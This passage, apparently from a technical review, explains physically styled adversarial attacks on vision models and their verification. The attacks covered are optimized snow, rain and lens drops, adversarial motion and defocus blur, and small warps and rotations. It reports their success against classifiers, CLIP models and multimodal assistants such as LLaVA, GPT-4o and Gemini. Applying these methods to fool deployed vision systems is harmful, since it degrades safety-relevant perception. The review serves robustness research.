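| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 23.42 | 11.77 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.29 | 16.28 | 14.62 | 13.82 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 8.67 | 7.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 9.81 | 12.96 |
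| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 7.91 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 5.53 | 14.68 |

For RAFT, optimizing 3,000 flakes did about as much damage as adding another 2,000 at random. For FlowNet2, the extra random flakes did far more damage than optimization. In ImageNet-UA, by contrast, unoptimized snow lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by less than half a point. Even ordinary falling snow disrupts flow networks, since it puts thousands of small moving objects into the scene.

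The networks rank very differently under optimized snow and the pixel attack (the last two columns of optimized results). FlowFormer is the least robust to the pixel attack but the most robust to snow, while FlowNet2 is the second most robust to the pixel attack but the least robust to snow. Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that the networks most robust to norm-bounded attacks are disproportionately sensitive to weather. SpyNet fits this only partly, since it is the most robust to the pixel attack but falls in the middle for snow. Only the rankings are comparable, because the pixel changes were tiny and the snowflakes were plainly visible.

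Their explanation is that the accurate networks treat each flake as a small moving object, while the others spread its motion over the surroundings. The column for random flakes supports this, since FlowNet2 is already the worst and FlowFormer the best before any optimization. Optimization adds 3 to 6 pixels for every network, so most of the reversal comes from how the networks handle snow in general rather than from a particular weakness to optimized snow. Training on random snow also made RAFT less sensitive to optimized snow.

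The same renderer can produce rain, sparks and fog. On the smaller set of frames, optimized rain changed RAFT's estimates by 9.53 pixels and snow changed them by 11.20. Optimized fog, made of 60 large clouds, changed them by only 0.92. Random fog changed them by 3.59 on the full training set, so the fog attack may not have worked as intended.

*Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2022), an earlier paper by the same team, tested whether snow optimized for one network harms another, and found that it mostly harms the network it was optimized for. The paper measured how far the predicted motion was from the attacker's target of zero motion, so a lower number means a stronger attack. For GMA, random snow gave 12.25, snow optimized for the other two networks gave 10.33 and 10.67, and snow optimized for GMA itself gave 4.42. Snow optimized for other networks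 had no useful effect on SpyNet.

### A whole rainstorm from six numbers

The rain attack by Hu and colleagues uses the same six parameters for all the streaks, whereas the particle attack has 24,000 parameters. The rain attack can change the rain's direction or make it heavier, but it can't position an individual streak, for example across a dog's face.

The attack targets OpenCLIP and three other models of the CLIP family. The attacker tries to shrink the margin, which is the image's similarity to the correct label minus its similarity to the closest wrong label. If an image of a dog has a similarity of 0.28 to "dog" and 0.24 to "sheep", the margin is 0.04, and the model errs once the margin drops below zero.

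The attack has two stages. The first mixes a fixed layer of rain into the photograph and optimizes only the strength of the mixture, between 2% and 70%. At 70%, the photograph keeps less than a third of its contrast, but penalties for changing its appearance discourage such extremes. The second stage uses CMA-ES to search over the six rain parameters and a set of artificial lights. It combines layers of rain rendered at several scales, so the image contains both fine and coarse streaks.

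Each light is a soft round spot with a position, a strength aᵢ and a radius rᵢ, and sᵢ is a pixel's distance from its centre. The program adds the spots into a map L and multiplies the image by a gain G:

$$L=\sum_i a_i\, e^{-s_i^2/(2r_i^2)}, \qquad G = 0.5\,L+0.5$$

A pixel keeps its brightness where L is 1 and becomes half as bright where no light reaches, because G is then 0.5. The lighting can therefore darken much of the image as well as brighten parts of it, although further penalties keep the average gain near a set level and discourage very bright spots. Each light adds four numbers to the six rain parameters, so an attack with five lights would search over 26 numbers, about a thousandth as many as the particle attack uses.

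The 300 test photographs come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and show objects from 30 categories. Hu and colleagues also ran the attack without its lighting and without its raindrops:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points lost, full attack | Points lost, no lighting | Points lost, no raindrops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 35% | 62 | 36 | 12 |
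| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 42% | 56 | 45 | 17 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 58% | 40 | 31 | 13 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 54% | 39 | 27 | 20 |

On OpenCLIP, rain alone lowers accuracy by 36 points and lighting alone by 12, but using both lowers it by 14 points more than the sum of the two. On the other three models, the separate drops add up to more than the drop from the full attack, presumably because some images fail under either one alone.

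Averaging the accuracy drop that rain causes alone with the drop it adds to lighting gives a reasonable estimate of rain's share of the damage. On OpenCLIP, accuracy falls 36 points with rain alone, 12 with lighting alone and 62 with both. Rain therefore adds 50 points to lighting, and the average of 36 and 50 is 43, or 69% of the total drop. The same calculation gives rain 75% of the damage on Meta-CLIP, 73% on EVA-CLIP and 59% on OpenAI's CLIP. Rain causes most of the damage, but saying "rain cuts accuracy from 97% to 35%" overstates its part because lighting contributes to that drop. The division is also approximate. The paper doesn't specify whether the fixed rain layer from the first stage remained in the version without raindrops, and if it did, rain caused some of the damage attributed to lighting.

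Optimizing six shared parameters worked far better here than optimizing the two parameters of uniform haze in *AdvHaze*, where success stayed below 10%. The number of parameters is probably not the only reason, since streaks add edges that were not in the scene and the haze attack kept its density within a narrow range. If the renderer also draws new streak positions for each candidate, CMA-ES can benefit from a lucky layout, which the six parameters don't control.

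Hu and colleagues report no test with random rain, but their first stage is a partial substitute for one. On Meta-CLIP, a fixed rain layer with an optimized strength caused errors on at most 12.7% of the images. With the same settings, the second stage raised the total to 57.7%. Some of the increase comes from lighting, but the result still suggests that the form of the rain matters as well as its amount.

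Hu and colleagues then tested the finished images on models that write captions and answer questions, without optimizing the rain any further. Both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP answered 68% of the questions correctly on clean images and 38% on rainy ones. InstructBLIP's caption score fell from 76.5 to 42.9. GPT-4o did the grading. The tested models take their image encoders from the CLIP family, and the rain was optimized against the matching encoders, so the results show transfer to a new task but not to an unknown vision system. The tested models are also all open models from 2023 or early 2024 with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

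### Drops and flakes on the lens

Water can also collect on the camera lens. A drop there is so close that it appears large and out of focus, and it stays in place while the scene moves behind it. It is simpler to imitate than falling rain because the renderer needs no depth map.

The crudest imitation, *fakeWeather* (Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues, 2022), uses no optimization. It pastes fixed, hand-drawn patterns of rain, snow and hail onto images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each snowflake is a single near-white pixel, and by the published recipe the snow pattern covers about 150 of the 1,024 pixels, or 15% of the image. The three networks tested misclassified between 30% and 82.5% of the altered images, depending on the pattern. These rates include images that the networks would have got wrong anyway. The network with the 30% rate already misclassified about 20% of clean images, so the snow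 may have added only about ten points.

Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique (2023), in *AdvRain*, instead searched for the most harmful places to put the drops. They simulated drops on the lens by blurring small patches of the image. The search tries random positions, concentrating on the regions that most influence the classifier's output, as mapped by a method called Grad-CAM. Although the attack uses the same pattern of drops for all images of a class, twenty drops lowered average accuracy by more than 45% for VGG-19 on ImageNet, and by more than 40% for ResNet-34 on a smaller dataset.

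A third approach learns what drops look like from photographs. *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. It was trained on 1,119 pairs of photographs with and without real drops. The generator turns 64 random numbers into a pattern of drops that suits the scene, and the attack adjusts those numbers by following the gradient. The attack succeeded on 88.4% of images on average across six classifiers, compared with 98.2% for the best pixel attack. Even unoptimized drops from this generator are biased toward causing errors, because its training also rewarded drops that raised a ResNet-50's loss.

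Liu and colleagues also tested real water. They sprayed drops on a sheet of glass, held it in front of a camera pointed at a computer screen, and moved it around for five seconds per image. They counted a success if any frame of the video fooled the classifier, which happened for 92% of the images in a general dataset and for 54% and 59% in two sets of traffic signs. They give no matching figures for dry glass, so photographing a screen may account for some of the errors. The counting rule also matters a great deal, because five seconds of video contain over a hundred frames at ordinary frame rates. Nobody optimized the drops, but taking the worst frame is a random search with over a hundred tries.

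## How can motion blur and defocus blur be made adversarial?

Blur spreads the light already in a photograph, whereas snow and rain add marks to it. Each pixel of a blurred image is a weighted average of the pixels around it in the sharp one. These weights form the blur kernel, and a blur attack searches for the kernel most likely to cause an error.

### Blur as a weighted average

Write J for the sharp image, I for the blurred one, and k for the weights that pixel p gives to its neighbours q:

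$$I_p=\sum_q k_{pq}J_q,\qquad k_{pq}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_q k_{pq}=1$$

The weights sum to one, which preserves the image's overall brightness. They are also never negative, so each new pixel value lies between the darkest and brightest pixels being averaged. Negative weights sharpen an image instead of blurring it.

A row of four pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1 has an edge between dark and light in the middle. An even kernel, which gives a weight of a third each to the pixel and its two neighbours, turns the middle two values into 0.33 and 0.67, softening the edge without moving it. With weights of 0.1 for the left neighbour, 0.3 for the pixel itself and 0.6 for the right neighbour, the middle two values become 0.6 and 0.9, and the edge moves left by about two-thirds of a pixel. An attacker can therefore use uneven weights to shift outlines as well as soften them. No kernel has any effect in an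 area of uniform colour, so a blur attack can alter only edges and texture.

Different causes of blur produce kernels of different shapes. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) uses disks for poor focus, straight bars for steady motion and irregular paths for camera shake. A straight bar varies only in length and angle. According to *Estimation of motion blur kernel parameters using regression convolutional neural networks* (2023), a classifier would need 13,034 output classes to distinguish the kernels from 99 lengths and 180 angles. An attacker could try that many kernels on each photograph without using gradients.

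The bar has even weights because a steadily moving camera spends equal time at each point of its path. Weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would mean the camera spent 60% of the exposure at one end.

### The ABBA attack

*Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the motion-based adversarial blur attack (ABBA). Its most flexible version gives every pixel its own kernel. Each kernel starts with a weight of 1 on the pixel itself, which leaves the image unchanged, and the attack then adjusts the weights along the gradient. The budget ε caps the number of non-zero weights in a kernel, at 15 in the main tests. The pixel itself must also keep the largest weight, which rules out the kernel 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 but allows 0.1, 0.5, 0.4. The allowed kernel turns the middle of the row into 0.4 and 0.9, so it still moves the edge.

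Neighbouring pixels can have unrelated kernels, so the result looks more like noise than motion. At 15 weights per pixel, a 299 by 299 pixel image needs about 1.3 million weights.

The full version of ABBA imitates a moving object in front of a background:

1. A neural network called PoolNet marks the most prominent object in the photograph.
2. The object and the background each get a shift, with a horizontal and a vertical part.
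3. The program divides each shift into equal steps and makes a copy of the image for every step.
4. It averages the copies, using one set of weights for all the object's pixels and another for all the background's.
5. The gradient updates both shifts and both sets of weights. The attack repeats this until the classifier errs, for at most ten rounds.

With 15 weights in each set, the attacker controls 2 × 15 + 4 = 34 numbers. The shifts can reach 40% of the image's size along each axis. Guo and colleagues found that motion at about 45 degrees caused the most errors, and attributed this to their use of a separate limit for each axis, which lets a diagonal movement be 41% longer than a horizontal one.

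They tested ABBA on the images of the 2017 competition that Gao and colleagues also used for haze. The target was Inception-v3, a classifier from 2015, and they then showed the same images to three other classifiers of that period:

| Attack | Success on Inception-v3 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian blur | 34.7% | 18–26% |
| Optimized shifts, even weights | 36.4% | 19–21% (two models) |
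| One shift and one kernel for the whole image | 62.4% | 29–34% |
| Separate object and background (full ABBA) | 65.6% | 30–34% |
| One kernel per pixel | 89.2% | 66–71% |
| TIDIM, a strong pixel attack | 98.5% | 61–75% |

Separating the object from the background added only three points on Inception-v3 and at most about one point on the other models, although the paper credits it with much better transfer. Uneven weights added about 29 points. With even weights, which correspond to steady motion, the attack barely outperformed a fixed Gaussian blur. Most of ABBA's advantage over plain blur therefore comes from exposure patterns that a steadily moving camera would not produce.

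Plain blur with even weights fooled two of the other models about 20% of the time, and ABBA fooled them about 30%, so optimizing the weights added only 10 to 12 points to the transfer rates on those models.

Against four models with defences against pixel attacks, ABBA succeeded 31% to 49% of the time, about as often as TIDIM. The version of ABBA with one kernel per pixel succeeded 63% to 73% of the time. Plain Gaussian blur fooled these models 17% to 24% of the time.

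Guo and colleagues used BRISQUE, a score computed from image statistics, to measure how natural the images looked. ABBA's score stayed good as its success rate rose, while the scores of most pixel attacks got worse. But BRISQUE does not measure whether a blur matches any possible motion, and it cannot replace human judges. In a small real-world test, Guo and colleagues reproduced some of the blurs by moving a phone camera. Other researchers have used sound to shake a camera and blur its view.

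### Deblurring as a defence

A system could try to sharpen its images before classifying them. Guo and colleagues tested this with DeblurGAN-v2, a network trained to remove ordinary motion blur. The table gives the attacks' success rates on Inception-v3:

| Blur | No deblurring | Standard DeblurGAN-v2 | DeblurGAN-v2 retrained on ABBA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 65.3% | 31.4% | 22.9% |
| Even weights | 36.4% | 15.2% | 26.4% |

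The standard network removed about half of the errors caused by ABBA on this model and a slightly larger share of those caused by even-weighted blur. The difference was larger on two other models. On Inception-v4, for example, deblurring removed 22% of the errors caused by ABBA but 52% of those caused by even-weighted blur.

Guo and colleagues describe retraining as promising. The retrained network handled ABBA better, but the last column shows that it handled ordinary motion blur much worse. Cameras regularly produce ordinary motion blur, so this retraining would do more harm than good unless training on both kinds of blur prevents the loss.

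### Defocus and the depth map

An out-of-focus point spreads into a disk. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network*, give the disk's radius on the camera's sensor as

$$r=\frac{A}{2}\cdot\frac{f}{D}\cdot\frac{|D-P|}{P-f}$$

where A is the diameter of the lens opening (not the airlight of the fog formula), f the focal length, D the distance to the object and P the distance at which the lens is focused. Take a 50-millimetre lens with an opening of 28 millimetres, focused at 2 metres. A point 4 metres away makes a disk with a radius of about 0.18 millimetres. If the sensor is 36 millimetres wide and the image 1,000 pixels wide, that is 5 pixels. Even a point on the horizon makes a disk of only 10 pixels. With a 3-millimetre opening, the point at 4 metres stays within about half a pixel and looks sharp.

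The defocus kernel for a radius of 5 pixels has about 79 equal weights. Once the lens and focus are fixed, the radius depends only on distance, so an attacker who keeps the blur physically realistic has little to adjust. They can change the focus or aperture, but both affect the whole scene predictably.

Huang and colleagues gave the attacker control of the distances instead. They trained a network to add bokeh, the soft background of portrait photographs, to a sharp image with the help of a depth map. Their attack, AdvBokeh, leaves this network and the photograph unchanged and runs 50 steps of PGD on the depth map. One version smooths the changes to the map, and another changes only the background. On 1,000 test images, the accuracies were:

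| Model | Sharp image | Ordinary bokeh | AdvBokeh | AdvBokeh, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.3% | 86.4% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| VGG | 89.0% | 80.7% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| DenseNet | 94.6% | 88.5% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 88.5% | 79.7% | 2.4% | 3.8% |

Ordinary bokeh lowered scores by about 7 points on average, and the attack lowered them by about 80 more. The larger drop probably doesn't show a severe weakness to defocus, because the depth changes were tiny. The basic attack could change each depth by at most 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 3 millimetres if that scale covered ten metres. For the lens in the example, moving a point at 4 metres by 3 millimetres changes the disk's radius by less than a hundredth of a pixel, so a real lens would produce practically the same picture.

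So the errors almost certainly come from the way the rendering network responds to noise in its depth input. Two other results support this. The network renders bokeh almost equally well without any depth map, so it does not depend on depth the way a lens does. The smoothed attack also needed a budget 27 times as large to do similar damage, as one would expect if fine noise caused most of the errors. AdvBokeh shows that a learned renderer can hide an adversarial pattern inside a plausible blur, but it provides little evidence about how differences in real depth affect a classifier.

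The pattern also works mainly on the model it was optimized for. On other models, the attacked images lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 points more than ordinary bokeh did. The smoothed version transferred worse than the basic one in all twelve model pairings.

### Mixing each pixel with a blurred copy

The blur attack in ImageNet-UA is much simpler. Kaufmann and colleagues make one copy of the photograph with a fixed Gaussian blur and optimize only how much of that copy to mix into each pixel. They also smooth these amounts across the image so that the strength of the blur varies gradually. The medium setting uses an L∞ budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.03.

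If a pixel takes a share m from the blurred copy, its kernel puts weight 1 − m on the sharp pixel and m on the Gaussian average. In the row 0, 0, 1, 1, using the even kernel instead of the Gaussian, the second pixel can take any value from 0 to 0.33 and the third any value from 0.67 to 1. The attack can soften the two sides of the edge by different amounts, but it can't produce the 0.6 and 0.9 that the uneven kernel gives.

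Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as an approximation of motion blur, but a Gaussian kernel has no direction, so the result is closer to uneven focus. Blur is not among the eight attacks that make up UA2. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite *Learning to Adversarially Blur Visual Object Tracking* (Guo, Cheng and others, 2021), which uses blur to attack object tracking, the task of following one object through a video.

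### More freedom, less realism

The blur attacks range from two adjustable numbers to more than a million:

| Blur | What the attacker controls | Numbers to choose | Realism lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line kernel | Length and angle | 2 | Near and far objects smear equally |
| Even-weighted ABBA | Shifts of object and background | 4 | The object's border can show false fringes |
| Full ABBA | The same shifts and two sets of weights | About 34 | The exposure no longer matches steady motion |
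| ImageNet-UA blur | A smoothed mixing share | One per pixel | Blur no longer follows motion or distance |
| AdvBokeh | The depth map | One per pixel | Depth contains noise that no scene has |
| ABBA with a kernel per pixel | Every weight | About 15 per pixel | Neighbouring pixels move independently |

The straight-line kernel is realistic when the camera turns slightly during the exposure, because turning shifts the whole view by nearly the same amount. It fits sideways camera movement less well, because nearby objects should then smear more than distant ones.

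The fringes in the second row follow from ABBA's formula. When the object and the background shift differently, nothing fills the gap the object leaves, and the two layers add up where they overlap. Full ABBA has the same flaw.

### Proving that no blur in a family causes errors

An attack can miss errors, so verification tries to prove that no perturbation in a given set changes the model's label for a given image. This is much easier when the set has few parameters. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) included blur among twelve image changes it set out to verify. *DeepCert* (2021) encoded blur as a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, but it gave formal proofs only for haze and evaluated blur by testing models on blurred images.

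Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, reduced each family of blurs to one variable. Let z run from 0 to 1, let K₀ be the kernel that changes nothing, and let K₁ be the full blur:

$$K(z)=(1-z)\,K_0+z\,K_1$$

This is the mixture from ImageNet-UA with a single share for the whole image. Every pixel changes linearly with z. For example, the middle two pixels in the row are z/3 and 1 − z/3. Brückner and Lomuscio put this step in front of the network as an extra layer whose only input is z. The verifier calculates a range for every value in the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is higher than the highest possible score of every other label, the proof is complete. If the ranges are too wide to settle this, the verifier splits the interval of z and checks the parts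 separately.

Their largest network was a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters, trained on CIFAR10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. They checked 50 images that it classified correctly. For motion blur with a 3 by 3 pixel kernel, they proved 35 to 42 of the images safe at every strength, depending on the angle. With a 9 by 9 kernel, more than a quarter of the image's width, they proved only 17 to 21 safe. Limiting z to 0.2 raised the number to 45 or 46, even for the large kernel. The verifier found an actual error for each remaining image, and no check timed out.

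An older method, used for comparison, covers all kernels of a given size at once by letting each pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values around it. For the row, it would have to allow 0, 1, 0, 1, a pattern no single kernel can produce. It proved none of the 197 cases in the comparison safe, even with 3 by 3 kernels.

A proof over one variable covers only a narrow set of blurs. At z = 0.5, the image is an equal mix of the sharp photograph and the fully blurred one, which is not what a camera records when it moves half as far. Proofs for motion at 0 and 45 degrees also don't cover motion at 30 degrees. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting each kernel weight vary within its own range. For horizontal motion, one verifier proved 169 of 300 cases safe and found errors in 73 under the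 one-variable kernels. Under the wider set, it proved 135 safe and found errors in 120. When every pixel could also change by up to 0.04, it proved only 50 safe.

Some of the added errors may come from changes in brightness rather than blur, because the definition of the wider set does not require the weights to sum to one. In the paper's example for angles from 0 to 45 degrees, eleven weights can each take any value from 0 to 0.2, so their sum can be anything from 0, which gives a black image, to 2.2, which more than doubles the brightness.

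The networks in that study had between 270,000 and 3.8 million parameters. ResNet-50, the standard target of the attacks in ImageNet-UA, has about 25 million, and its usual input has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR10 image. These proofs therefore don't yet cover the models that most blur attacks target, or the much larger vision models of 2026.

Verification methods may still suit small, specialized systems. *veriFIRE* (2026) applies verification to an industrial wildfire detector. The manufacturer's own blur function was too complex for the verifier, so the researchers trained a small network to imitate it from four parameters and placed that network in front of the detector. The proof therefore covers the imitation, not the original function, but the researchers consider the difference negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

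## How do small warps of an image cause errors?

A warp only moves parts of an image by small distances, without adding anything to it. An uneven blur kernel can also shift an outline by part of a pixel, but as a side effect of blurring.

### Flow fields

A flow field gives each pixel of the new image a displacement, and the pixel takes the value at the displaced position in the original. That position usually falls between pixels, so the program interpolates. If a pixel has the value 0.2 and its right-hand neighbour has 0.8, a displacement of 0.25 pixels to the right gives a new value of 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

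In two dimensions, the program mixes the four pixels q that surround the displaced position (a, b):

$$x'_p=\sum_{q} x_q\,(1-|a-a_q|)(1-|b-b_q|)$$

If the displacement in the example also points half a pixel down, and the two pixels below have values 0.4 and 0.6, the lower pair gives 0.45. The result is halfway between 0.35 and 0.45, or 0.40.

An attacker can follow the gradient because the value changes smoothly with the displacement. In the first example, the slope is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per pixel, so moving another 0.1 pixels to the right adds 0.06. Like blur, warping does not change an area of uniform colour, where the slope is zero.

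### The spatially transformed attack

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, optimized a separate displacement for every pixel. Without a further constraint, neighbouring pixels could take their values from unrelated places and the picture would break up. Their attack therefore minimizes the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}+\tau\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\lVert v_p-v_q\rVert_2$$

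The first term is the gap between the model's highest score for any other label and its score for the wrong label the attacker wants. In the second, v is a pixel's displacement and N(p) is the set of its neighbours. Two neighbours with displacements of 0.25 and 0.05 pixels in the same direction add 0.4 to the sum, because it counts their difference of 0.2 once for each pixel. Two neighbours that both move 3 pixels in the same direction add nothing, so the penalty discourages tearing but not shifting the whole image. Xiao and colleagues set τ to 0.05.

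On CIFAR10, the attack made one network give the chosen wrong label to 99.6% of images and another to 98.8%. Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 people pairs of larger photographs, one original and one warped, for two seconds. People picked the warped one as more realistic 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

Averaging each pixel with its neighbours restored the correct label for only about half of the attacked CIFAR10 images. When Xiao and colleagues included the averaging step in the attack, its success rate returned to nearly 100%.

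### From a penalty to a bound

A penalty discourages large distortions but doesn't forbid them. Suppose one model fails under warps of half a pixel and another fails only under warps of three pixels. An attack that can keep warping the image until it succeeds may score nearly 100% against both, so its success rate wouldn't show which model is more robust. A failure is also hard to interpret because it depends on τ as well as on the model.

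The elastic attack in ImageNet-UA replaces the penalty with a bound. In the 2020 version, Kang, Sun and colleagues optimize a displacement field W in which no pixel may move more than ε pixels along either axis. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, they then smooth the field with a Gaussian kernel of 25 by 25 pixels and a standard deviation of about 3. Smoothing averages the displacements, so the final field also stays within the bound.

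The smoothing also removes most of the attacker's control over single pixels. With a standard deviation of 3, the kernel has a weight of about 0.018 at its centre. If one entry of W is 4 pixels and the rest are zero, the pixel there moves by only about 0.07 pixels. To move it by 4 pixels, the attacker has to move the whole surrounding patch the same way.

Limiting the size of a warp lets researchers report accuracy at each size. Kang, Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on the elastic attack, using a 100-class part of ImageNet. The best accuracy under attack was 85.9% with a limit of 0.25 pixels, 75.6% with 4 pixels and 22.5% with 16. Training on L∞ and elastic attacks together gave less protection against warps than the best elastic training. A model trained on L2 pixel attacks seemed to resist small warps well, but tests with larger warps showed that its protection did not carry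 over.

The 2023 version sets an L2 budget of 0.25 for the elastic attack at the medium setting. At that setting, ResNet-50 scored 4.4%, ConvNeXt-V2-large 39.1% and DINOv2 42.6%, while people still labelled 92.0% of the warped images correctly. Unlike unoptimized snow, unoptimized warps also did some harm. In a separate test on 1,000 images, they lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 62.8%, and optimized warps lowered it to 22.2%. The same optimized images lowered the accuracy of a small vision transformer and a small ConvNeXt-V2 by only 6 to 8 points more than unoptimized warps did, so most of the added damage was specific to ResNet-50.

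Kaufmann and colleagues include two other warps outside the eight main attacks. The block-shift attack, which they call Klotski, cuts the image into blocks and optimizes a shift for each one. The whirlpool attack twists the image around several points and optimizes the strength of each twist.

### Why a small warp is a large pixel change

A pixel's value changes by roughly its displacement times the slope of the image there. In the first example, the change is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, or 38 of 255 brightness levels, although nothing moved more than a quarter of a pixel. The extreme case is black and white stripes that are each one pixel wide. Shifting them by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, but the picture looks the same.

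Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, measured this on ImageNet with an attack that looks for the smallest warp that works. Let g be the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one, which is negative while the model is right. For a grey image, each round of the attack computes

$$v_p=-\frac{g}{\sum_q\lVert D_q\rVert^2}\,D_p,\qquad D_p=\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_p}\nabla x_p$$

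D is large only at pixels where the model is sensitive and the image changes steeply, so the warp concentrates on edges. If the gap g is −2 and a single pixel has a D of 4, that pixel must move by half a pixel to close the gap. If 100 pixels have a D of 4, each needs to move by only 0.005 pixels. The attack also smooths the warp field with a narrow Gaussian. It needed about four rounds per image.

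| Model | Success | Largest displacement, average | Largest pixel change, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 98.9% | 0.60 pixels | 52 of 255 levels |
| ResNet-101 | 99.8% | 0.56 pixels | 48 of 255 levels |

A common limit for pixel attacks on ImageNet is 2 levels, about 25 times smaller. Most of these warped images are therefore far outside the perturbation set that a norm-bounded attack searches and a defence against it covers.

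Training on pixel attacks can still help against warps. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this training cut the success rate of ADef, a warping attack, from over 99% to 7% on one network and 20% on another. The attack by Xiao and colleagues succeeded 28% to 50% of the time on similarly trained digit networks. Their attack doesn't limit how far pixels can move, which may account for part of the difference.

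### Rotations and shifts

Rotating and shifting an image also follows a flow field, but three numbers determine the whole field: an angle and two distances. Engstrom and colleagues compared gradient steps with a full grid search on two smaller datasets as well as on ImageNet:

| Accuracy | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Gradient steps, rotation and shift | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
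| Grid, shifts only | 89.8% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Grid, rotations only | 71.0% | 24.7% | 45.0% |
| Grid, rotation and shift | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR10, the worst of ten random draws cut accuracy to 20.1%, far lower than 200 gradient steps did. Each step covered 1% of a parameter's range, so 200 steps could have crossed it twice, but they got stuck. On CIFAR10 and ImageNet they stopped at low peaks of the loss, and on MNIST in large flat regions. The angles that cause errors are also scattered, so a model may misclassify an image at one angle and classify it correctly a few degrees further on.

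Gradients work poorly for rotations, probably in part because they depend only on the pixels next to each sampled position. A rotation of 30 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by 52 pixels, and the gradient is a poor guide to what the model will do that far away. Gradients work better for elastic warps, partly because these move each pixel only a short way. Even so, Kang, Sun and colleagues found elastic warps harder to optimize than their other attacks, so they used 30 steps for them in training instead of 10.

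Small warps cause errors even when they push no part of the image out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole image in view, and the grid search still lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet model trained on such images from 73.6% to 15.4%. Training on L∞ pixel attacks gave little or no protection. It raised accuracy under the grid search from 2.8% to 6.0% on CIFAR10 but lowered it from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST.

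### Newer models

Small shifts still affected much larger models. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a slight turn of the camera, which brings a new strip of the scene into the picture at one edge. A shift of one pixel significantly changed how models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2 represented about 40% of the test images.

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. They shifted each image sideways in eight ways, by 4 to 16 pixels, and moved the pixels pushed off one edge to the other. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, changed its answer on 8% of the shifted images, but at least one of the eight shifts changed its answer on 19% of the original images. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%. When the images were rotated 30 degrees each way, at least one of the two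 rotations changed the answer on 15% of images for GPT-4o and 16% for Gemini.

Shifting an image slightly can correct a model's answer as well as make it wrong. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found that shifts turned 694 of Qwen3-VL-2B's correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones, so average accuracy barely moved. An attacker would keep only the harmful shifts, so worst-case accuracy would fall much further. Wani and colleagues also found that larger models were more accurate but no more stable. They tested a few fixed shifts and rotations, so an optimized warp would probably change more answers.

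### Proofs for rotations

Proving that no rotation within a range causes an error is harder than doing so for a one-variable blur, because each pixel's value follows a curve rather than a straight line as the angle changes. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) improves a method called DeepG, which encloses each curve between two straight lines. The program renders the image at several angles and fits a line below the sampled values. It then uses a limit on how fast the pixel can change to lower the line until it is also below the values at the angles in between.

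For example, suppose the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change by at most 2 per degree, and the program checks the middle of every interval of 0.1 degrees. The gap can then shrink by at most 0.1 between a check and either end of its interval. A second line bounds the values from above, and a verifier carries both lines through the network. Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA made this up to 526 times faster by running it on graphics processors. They want such proofs for networks that detect runways during landing.

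Real cameras also turn up, down and sideways, which changes the perspective. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers these movements for small benchmark networks. For turns of up to 5 degrees on CIFAR10, it reports 69% of cases as robust when the camera rotates around its viewing axis, 10% when it turns up or down, and 7% when it turns sideways. Some of the difference may arise because turning the camera up, down or sideways also moves the scene across the frame, and the test fills the gap with black. For traffic signs, it reports 0% as robust for every movement, but many of those checks ran out of time, so some of the cases may be robust but unproven.

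### Heat shimmer and water on glass

Hot air above a road and water on a windscreen bend light, so they displace parts of the view much as a flow field does. Heat shimmer is the closer match because it moves small patches of a distant scene by slightly different amounts. But it changes many times a second, and a camera averages the changes over the exposure, which adds blur. Objects seen through more hot air also wobble more, whereas the elastic attack does not account for distance.

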